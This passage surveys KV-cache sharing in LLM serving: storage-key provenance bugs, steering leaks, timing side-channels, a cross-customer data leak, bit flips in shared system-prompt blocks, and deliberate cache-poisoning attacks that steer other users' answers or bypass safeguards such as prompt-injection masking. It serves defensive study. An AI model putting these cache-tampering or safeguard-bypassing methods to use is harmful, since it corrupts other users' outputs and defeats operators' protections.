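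Refusals can also carry over between model generations. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (Rasymas, 2026) converts one model's cache into another's format, so that the second model can take over a long conversation without rereading it. With caches translated in either direction between Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B, the receiving model performed as well as with its own cache, except that 6% of refusals carried over from the source model. Operators who plan to share caches between models should therefore test refusals with the transferred cache, since neither model's own safety results cover that combination.

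### Storage keys that leave out how an entry was made

A server can also reuse another model's cache by accident. vLLM's local prefix cache keeps different adapters apart because its hash covers them. Large services often add a second store that many machines share, and this store looks up entries with a storage key of its own. (A storage key is a label for a block of the cache and has nothing to do with the keys used in attention.)

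*Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines three programs that connect vLLM to a shared store. All three derive the storage key from the tokens, the model's name and sometimes a few technical settings. They leave out the adapter, the precision and version of the weights, and the salt that restricts sharing to a trusted group. If two requests differ only in what the key omits, the second receives the first one's entries, and the server reports no error.

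Song and colleagues then measured the effect by filling the store under one configuration and reading from it under another. The last row comes from SGLang, another serving system:

| What the storage key omitted | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight precision | 40 prompts, with unquantised and 8-bit weights | All 40 collided and 34 outputs diverged |
| Adapter | 100 film reviews, with adapters trained to give opposite labels | Accuracy fell from 94% to 64% |
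| Weight version | 300 film reviews, with versions trained to give opposite labels | Accuracy fell by 14.3 points at 0.5 billion parameters and by 1.4 at 32 billion |
| Number format of the cache | Film reviews and reasoning questions | Accuracy fell to about 47% on reviews and to zero on reasoning |

The changes in the first row ranged from rewording to factual disagreement, but mixing precisions caused no significant loss of accuracy on the tasks that Song and colleagues could grade. The drop for the largest model in the third row is too small to distinguish from chance. Models trained to give opposite labels are also a harsh test of cache sharing. When a base model and its instruction-tuned version shared a store, 18 of 20 prompts received the other model's entries, and accuracy stayed at 94%.

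Where two models disagreed, replacing a quarter of one model's cached prompt, about 33 tokens, with the other model's entries lowered accuracy from 92% to 76%. Replacing more made little further difference.

The frequency of such mix-ups in practice is uncertain, because records of real traffic do not show which configuration wrote each entry. In two artificial workloads, between 1.5% and 83.5% of requests received entries written by a different configuration. The rate stays low when the needed entries are in each machine's local cache, and rises when requests move between machines. The worst case is a new machine that starts during a model update with an empty local cache. In a test, such a machine read the old version's entries for all 100 requests, and its accuracy was 73%, compared with 92% when the storage keys distinguished the versions.

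A safe storage key has to meet two conditions for any given text:

```
different configurations produce different entries   →   different storage keys
two requests may not share entries                   →   different storage keys
```

Song and colleagues meet them by adding a hash of the adapter, weight precision, weight version, cache format and salt. An adapter's name is a poor identifier because someone can replace the weights without changing the name. In SGLang, this caused a new adapter to receive the old one's entries for an entire 5,376-token prefix. Hashing the adapter's contents avoids the problem and lets two copies of the same adapter share entries. The part of the server that looks up entries and the part that writes them must use the same information, or the server stops reusing valid entries.

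The repair changed the time to first token by at most 0.34 milliseconds, less than the variation between runs. It needs more storage because the server keeps a separate copy for each configuration. In one test, the same prefixes took 214 MB for one configuration and 856 MB for four. When storage was fixed and the extra copies no longer fit, throughput fell from 42 to 15 requests per second.

### Steered entries in a shared store

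Ordinary storage keys also leave out steering settings. If an operator steers the model while it processes a common system prompt, later requests with the same prompt can reuse the altered entries, even if nobody meant to steer those requests.

Cache steering in the style of Belitsky and colleagues alters the cache at a single token near the end of the prompt. vLLM shares only full blocks, so the risk that later requests reuse the edit depends on where the blocks end. With 16 tokens per block, a 100-token prompt fills six blocks and leaves four tokens in a seventh. If the edited token is one of those four, its block can be shared only after the first 12 tokens of the reply have filled it, and its hash then covers those 12 tokens too. Another user's request is unlikely to include them, but the next turn of the same conversation will, so the steering can continue after the operator has switched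 it off. If the prompt has exactly 96 tokens, the edited token is in a full block, and any longer prompt that begins with the same 96 tokens can reuse that block.

Edits can also spread to other requests without a cache lookup. vLLM normally copies a shared block before writing to it, but a steering tool that changes the memory directly might skip that copy. It would then steer every request using the block at the time.

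Sharing can also disable a safeguard, if the server loads unmodified entries where modified ones are needed. CachePrune has to mask untrusted text while the model processes it. If the store already holds unmasked entries for the same text and prefix, the server may load those and never apply the mask. KVEraser carries both risks. The server could load its replacement entries for a user who needs the erased passage, or load the original entries back into the conversation from which the operator removed them.

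Song and colleagues did not test steering, but their design allows new fields in the storage key. A field for steering would have to identify the vector, its strength, the layers and the edited positions. A simpler option is to give all steered requests a salt of their own, provided that every store uses it. Their method for finding settings missing from the key would also work here. It processes the same text under two configurations and flags any storage key that leads to different contents. However, it checks only the settings the operator lists, so it would not detect a missing steering field if the operator forgot to list steering.

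### What other users could learn

A stored cache is about as sensitive as the text it came from, so an operator should protect it as carefully as conversation logs. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) analyses the privacy risks, including the recovery of a user's text from cached vectors. Recovery is possible because a token's value in the first layer depends only on which token it is. If the model's weights are public, someone who has the cache can identify the token from that value. Rasymas used this when translating caches. Decoding the tokens from the lowest layer's entries raised the receiving model's recall of a planted detail from 0.09 to 0.99 in contexts of 2K to 32K tokens.

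Users can also receive each other's entries through a fault. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) describes a case in which a wrong setting triggered a bug in SGLang. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026) reports that 155 responses contained text from other customers' requests between 27 August and 9 September 2026. The model accepted prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the cache on the machines that processed them held only 681,280, and every affected prompt exceeded that limit. Cloudflare knew about the gap but expected SGLang to reject longer prompts. Like most serving systems, SGLang did not clear memory between requests, so memory that a new request failed to overwrite could still hold someone else's entries.

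Shared caches can leak information even when every entry goes to the right request, because a reply starts sooner if the server already has the prompt's entries. The difference can be large, as with the 16-fold gain in Rajput's experiment. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* that anyone with ordinary access to the service can infer sensitive input from these delays.

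Song and colleagues measured how much this reveals when the shared store ignores the salt. An observer on another machine who had a list of possible prompts could tell which one a victim had sent, with perfect accuracy for up to ten candidates and 93% accuracy for 100. Timing did not reveal the text of a prompt that was not on the list, and very short prompts left no trace because the store keeps only chunks of a fixed size. Heavy load on the store also hid the signal. The risk is greatest for long, predictable texts, such as standard forms or known documents, when learning that someone submitted one breaches their privacy.

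The protection varies between products and versions. None of the three vLLM connectors included the salt, which is off by default. One release of SGLang applied it in both the local and the shared cache, while an earlier release did not. Song and colleagues also found a commercial service whose documentation describes a cache shared across all its machines with no isolation between customers.

Giving every user a separate cache removes the timing signal between users, but the server must then process common system prompts and documents again for each user. Chu and colleagues propose selective sharing, in which users share entries for harmless text and sensitive entries stay private. The operator must then correctly identify which text is sensitive. If the server also reuses passages in new contexts, the operator can't judge a passage by its text alone, because the entries for a public document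 cached after a user's name may encode that name.

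## Corrupted and tampered caches, and how to check them

The leak in Cloudflare's service began with a wrong setting and a software bug, and nobody had to attack anything. Cached entries can also go wrong through hardware faults or deliberate interference. The causes differ in how much access someone needs:

| Cause | Access needed | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software bug | None | A request reads or overwrites another request's entries |
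| Hardware fault | None if it is random; a program on the same processor if it is deliberate | A stored number changes |
| Text that the server later reuses | An ordinary account, if the server reuses passages in new contexts | The entries of a harmless passage carry traces of hostile text that came before it |
| Direct write access | Control of the server's memory, its cache store or the connection between machines | Someone replaces entries at will |

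### Bugs that lead a request to the wrong block

Servers such as vLLM and SGLang reserve one large region of GPU memory for the cache and divide it into blocks themselves. A general-purpose memory checker tracks the region but not the blocks within it. If a bug sends a request to the wrong block, the address is still valid, so the checker reports no error and the server does not crash.

*KVGUARD* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collects 29 bugs of this kind from the two projects' repair histories, 7 in vLLM and 22 in SGLang. In one vLLM bug, the scheduler moved a request's write position back into a block the request shared with another. The new entries overwrote part of the common prefix, and every later request with that prefix read the wrong entries. In an SGLang bug, the server freed a block that the prefix cache still listed, and another request filled it with unrelated text. In a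 second vLLM bug, the server restored one block but not another when it brought a prompt's entries back from ordinary memory, so the request read whatever the second block already contained.

Their tool, KVGuard, keeps a small "shadow" record for each block. The record lists the requests that may read or write the block, and marks which of its entries hold data from the block's current use. Here is one block as three requests use it:

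| Event | Request A | Request B | Request C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A receives the block | Write | | |
| B arrives with the same prefix | Read | Read | |
| A finishes | | Read | |
| B finishes | | | |
| C receives the block | | | Write |

After the last step, any access by A or B is an error. KVGuard also marks every entry as empty when C receives the block, so C cannot read what the earlier requests left behind. It makes five checks:

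| Moment | What KVGuard tests |
|---|---|
| The server assigns, shares or frees a block | A block it assigns is free, a block it shares is in use, and a block it frees has no other user |
| The server lists a request's blocks | The request has permission for every block on the list |
| The server copies the list to the GPU | The copy matches the original |
| A GPU program looks up a block | The lookup stays within that request's part of the list |
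| A GPU program reads or writes an entry | The request has the right permission, and an entry it reads holds data from the block's current use |

Cheong and colleagues tested KVGuard on the faulty and repaired versions for each of the 29 bugs. It reported a violation in every faulty version and none in the repaired ones. One vLLM bug caused 276 accesses to other requests' blocks per run, and 30 of 64 outputs differed from the repaired version's. Most of the bugs had no visible symptom in these runs. KVGuard also found eight new bugs, three in vLLM and five in SGLang.

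The shadow records take up at most 0.11% as much memory as the cache. The slowdown depends heavily on the model. With Qwen2.5-14B, each generated token took 3.0% longer on vLLM and 7.4% longer on SGLang. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, generation was 1.8 to 3.7 times slower on ordinary chat prompts, and up to 10.8 times slower on prompts of 2K to 8K tokens. NVIDIA's general memory checker slowed the small model far more, by a factor of 116 on vLLM. Cheong and colleagues intend KVGuard for testing new software, investigating incidents and checking a sample of production machines.

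KVGuard checks who owns a block and whether its entries are current, but it does not examine the numbers in them. An entry computed from a malicious web page or altered by a flipped bit passes all five checks if it is in the right block. The last check would probably have caught the Cloudflare leak, in which requests read memory that they had never filled, but only if a test had included a prompt too long for the cache.

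### One flipped bit in a shared system prompt

Yamamoto and Matsuura studied hardware faults in two papers, a conference paper from April and a longer follow-up from November. In both, they simulated faults in software by flipping single bits in the cached values of a system prompt that many requests shared. The main model was Qwen3-8B, which stores each cached number in 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits (the mantissa).

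The first paper, *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026), tested all 16 positions with 150 trials each. These four show the range:

| Flipped bit | Effect on the number | Responses that changed | Trials that ended in gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | Changes by less than 1% | 19.8% | 0 of 150 |
| Highest mantissa bit | Changes by 25% to 50% | 42.7% | 0 of 150 |
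| Sign | Reverses | 45.9% | 0 of 150 |
| Highest exponent bit | Becomes enormous, tiny or invalid | 91.9% | 127 of 150 |

The cached values in the shared blocks contained about 3.5 million numbers (1,024 per token in each layer, for 96 tokens and 36 layers). Changing one of these numbers by less than 1% altered a fifth of the responses. The model always picked its most likely token, so such a small change could affect its choice only where two tokens were nearly tied, but one different token can change all the text after it. In cache patching, a changed response is therefore very little evidence of what an entry contains unless a harmless edit of similar size leaves the response unchanged.

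The flip affected only requests that shared the block. In 120 trials, no response to a request with a different prefix changed. The share of changed responses stayed flat over 100 successive requests, because the server rereads a full block but never rewrites it. The damage lasts until the server evicts the block. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite records from a large cloud provider in which some system-prompt blocks were still in use after 1,200 minutes.

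A changed response can still be right. The second paper, *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026), therefore counted how often a flip turned a correct response into a wrong one. These are the results for the highest mantissa bit, flipped at 30 random places:

| Task | Correct responses that changed | Correct responses that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
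|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (short programs) | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice with reasoning) | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |

Flipping the sign bit gave nearly the same figures. A program can take many forms and still pass its tests, whereas a trivia answer is a few words long, and a different answer is usually a wrong one. (The 59% is somewhat too high, because the scoring rejected misspelled and reworded answers. The researchers' own reading of the responses gives 47%.)

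Almost all the harm occurred on questions the model was already unsure about. Yamamoto and Matsuura sampled 16 answers to each question without injecting faults, and called a question fragile if at least one answer was wrong. On TriviaQA, fragile questions made up about 11% of the cases and accounted for all 204 harmful changes. On MMLU-Pro, they made up half of the cases and accounted for 95% of the harmful changes. An operator can therefore estimate how exposed a service is without injecting faults, if it can score the answers.

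The researchers also tested a system prompt that forbade medical advice. A flip changed 17% of the refusals, but the model broke the rule in only 12 of 2,670 cases, all on the same two requests. Each time, it began with the required refusal and then made a medical claim. A filter that looks for refusal phrases would have passed these responses.

Some of these changes would have happened without a fault. Processing a request alongside different requests changes the rounding, and that alone made 1.5% of the MMLU-Pro answers wrong, compared with 3.8% for a flip. On the programs and the refusals, the change in rounding altered about as many responses as a flip did, but made none wrong. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), which put memory faults into unshared caches, also found only modest losses of accuracy. Faults in the cache generally did less harm than faults in the model's weights, and neither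 the early nor the late layers were consistently the most sensitive.

### How sharing multiplies the damage

If T is the share of correct responses that a flip changes, h the share that it makes wrong, and N the number of requests that read the block and would otherwise have got a correct response, then on average:

```
changed responses = T × N        wrong responses = h × N
```

If the block belongs to a single request, N is 1, and even on MMLU-Pro the flip causes only 0.038 wrong answers on average. If 10,000 requests share the block, the numbers are:

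| Task | Changed responses | Wrong responses | Wrong responses if the server catches the flip after 32 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 1,300 | 29 | 0.09 |
| TriviaQA | 53 | 31 | 0.10 |
| MMLU-Pro | 6,400 | 380 | 1.2 |

The fault does about the same harm in programs as in trivia, but counting changed responses would make it look over 20 times as serious for programs. Sharing a cache lets one fault affect every request that uses it. For random faults, this is partly offset because a server that keeps one copy instead of thousands has less memory in which a fault can occur. The offset would not apply to someone who could aim a fault at the shared copy.

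Aiming a bit flip at a cache is still hard. Researchers have flipped bits in the memory of some GPUs from an ordinary program, but the closest attack on a cache reached only the short-lived entries of a single request. Nobody has shown a physical attack on a long-lived shared block. Error-correcting memory turns most flips into errors that the hardware reports, though some cloud providers leave it off. No one has demonstrated such flips on GPUs with the high-bandwidth memory common in large data centres. vLLM's maintainers declined the researchers' proposed patch because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments. Faults can also happen by accident, but these experiments do not show how often.

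### Deliberate changes

Four studies of deliberate manipulation assume increasing amounts of access.

*HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes the attacker has an ordinary account on a server that reuses cached passages in new contexts and across users. It reports that contaminated entries in every layer led another user's request to a chosen wrong answer in 94% of tests on average. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) assumes the attacker controls one agent in a group that exchanges whole caches. An attacker with full knowledge of the receiving model cut the share of exactly correct answers from 32.3% to 7.7%. *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2025) assumes write access to the keys of selected layers, typically one in the middle of the model, and reports that a question-answering score fell from 77.4 to 7.2. *Whose Narrative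 is it Anyway?* (Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan, 2025) assumes that someone can read and write the cache during generation. It found that the text changed topic in 64 of 324 runs, all of which replaced entries in every layer.

The first scenario needs the least access, but the contaminated entries must enter the shared cache before clean ones do, and someone else must reuse them before they are evicted. Most of the tests also gave the attacker a copy of the model. When the attacker had no copy, the chosen answer appeared in 9% to 46% of tests. The scenario mostly does not apply to servers that compute each document's entries separately from any user's text, as Ikeda and colleagues do. Exact prefix caching prevents it entirely.

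Direct write access is a much stronger assumption. Someone who controls a server's memory can usually change the prompt or the reply as well, which is simpler. The assumption is more plausible when the server sends caches to a store that many machines share or to another agent.

These experiments provide cruder causal evidence than the swaps in earlier sections. Ganesh and colleagues confirm that cached entries can override the visible text, since the prompt never changed. Their design implies that 108 of the runs replaced every layer, so about 59% of those changed topic. The other 216 replaced only the first or last quarter of the layers, and none of those changed topic. A change of topic may not require replacing every layer, though, because they never replaced the middle layers alone, where persona transplants and value shifts worked best. They also infer that the model plans early, because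 a summary table about the original topic often appeared at the end. But the model could have worked out the table from the original prompt, which was still in the cache. All their runs used the same pair of prompts.

Hossain and colleagues show that badly damaged keys ruin the output, as the attention formula predicts. They damaged the keys with noise, zeros and rotations but made no matching edit to the values, so their tests do not show what information the keys carried.

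### What each defence catches

The defences protect against different failures:

| Defence | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate caches for each user | Passages that another user contaminated | Faults and bugs, and contamination from a page that the same user opened earlier |
| Provenance in the storage key | Entries from a different adapter, precision or model version | Any change to an entry after storage, and any setting the key leaves out |
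| Checksum on each block | Changes after the server computed the checksum | Entries that were wrong from the start |
| Keyed checksum or watermark | Deliberate changes in storage or transit | A sender that has the key and produces a bad cache |
| Full recomputation from the text | Every fault in the old entries | Hostile or false text that is still in the prompt |

Separate caches lose much of the saving from reuse. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) presents a compromise called VeilKV, which encrypts stored blocks but still lets requests share one copy of a public prefix. Before releasing a block, the server verifies the block's identity, its link to the preceding text and a cryptographic proof that nobody has altered it.

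The mix-ups that Song and colleagues found show why servers need to label each cache entry with its provenance. But the label won't reveal a flipped bit in the entry's contents, because the flip doesn't change the label.

Yamamoto and Matsuura had vLLM compute a checksum of each block's contents when it stored the block and check it at every reuse. This caught all 120 bit flips they injected and raised no false alarms in 3,000 normal requests. They measured no slowdown, but they sent one request at a time on a machine whose CPU and GPU share memory. On a server with a separate GPU, each check requires moving the block to the CPU, which for a 4,000-token prefix means moving about 560 MiB per request. A bit can also flip between the check and the use, so the method guarantees only that a flip affects at most one batch of requests.

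A checksum cannot catch an entry that the model computed correctly from a bad context, because it compares the entry only with its own earlier state:

```
when storing:        c = hash(entry)
when reusing:        is hash(entry) = c ?

what would be needed:
                     is entry = model(the right preceding text, this passage) ?
```

If a hostile passage shaped the entry, its checksum c is correct for the contaminated entry and will match every time. Answering the last question takes a new prefill, the work the cache was meant to save.

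The same gap can let an error from a hardware fault persist after the damaged entry is repaired. A new request computes the entries for its own text while reading those of the shared system prompt. If a bit in the prompt's entries has flipped, the new entries carry the error, and the server then gives them valid checksums. vLLM identifies blocks by their tokens, so a continuing conversation can still match those later entries after the system prompt is restored. To remove the error, the server would have to discard every block computed after the damaged one. Yamamoto and Matsuura did not test this scenario, but they found that the error spreads through such entries. On TriviaQA, a flip harmed 0.31% of new requests, compared with 0.16% of requests whose own text was in the cache before the flip.

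An ordinary checksum also does little against someone who can replace both the entry and the checksum. Brito and Baquero use a keyed checksum, which nobody can compute without a secret key. It covers the sender, the session, the model, the accompanying message and the cache itself. The receiver accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. But an agent that someone else controls can still sign a harmful cache with a valid key. Brito and Baquero tried filtering out such caches by their unusual size, but the filter rejected none of 100 when the attack kept the size normal.

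Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, hide a secret pattern in the cached numbers instead. They recognised it at all 1,500 hand-offs between agents, with no false positives. When someone altered 17 of the 36 layers, they identified exactly those layers. The pattern did not measurably hurt accuracy, which was 92.4% on arithmetic problems with it and 92.0% without it. Beheshti and Xu argue that this closes the gap Brito and Baquero left, since even a compromised agent needs the key. But each agent in their design holds its own key, so a compromised agent can mark its own bad output. They acknowledge this elsewhere, and rely on earlier agents' marks to catch part of the problem.

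Recomputing only part of a passage does not reliably remove contamination, just as it did not reliably update a changed fact. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed half of the reused entries, the chosen wrong answer still appeared in 31% to 49% of cases. When they recomputed 80% using the two strategies they tried as defences, it appeared in 12% to 13% of cases, but this took about 3.5 times as much computation as recomputing 20%.

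An operator could also recompute a random sample of cached blocks and compare the results. Blocks shared by many requests are more likely to be checked, because each use is another chance of selection. If the server checks 1% of uses, it has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of checking a given block at least once in 300 uses. The comparison needs some tolerance, since recomputation rarely gives exactly the same numbers. That tolerance would hide a flip in the lowest mantissa bit, which is as small as a rounding error but still changed a fifth of the responses. Servers that reuse passages in new contexts would need a much wider tolerance, because even their clean entries differ from recomputed ones. Zhang and colleagues recommend rejecting entries that differ too much, but they leave the choice of threshold to future systems.
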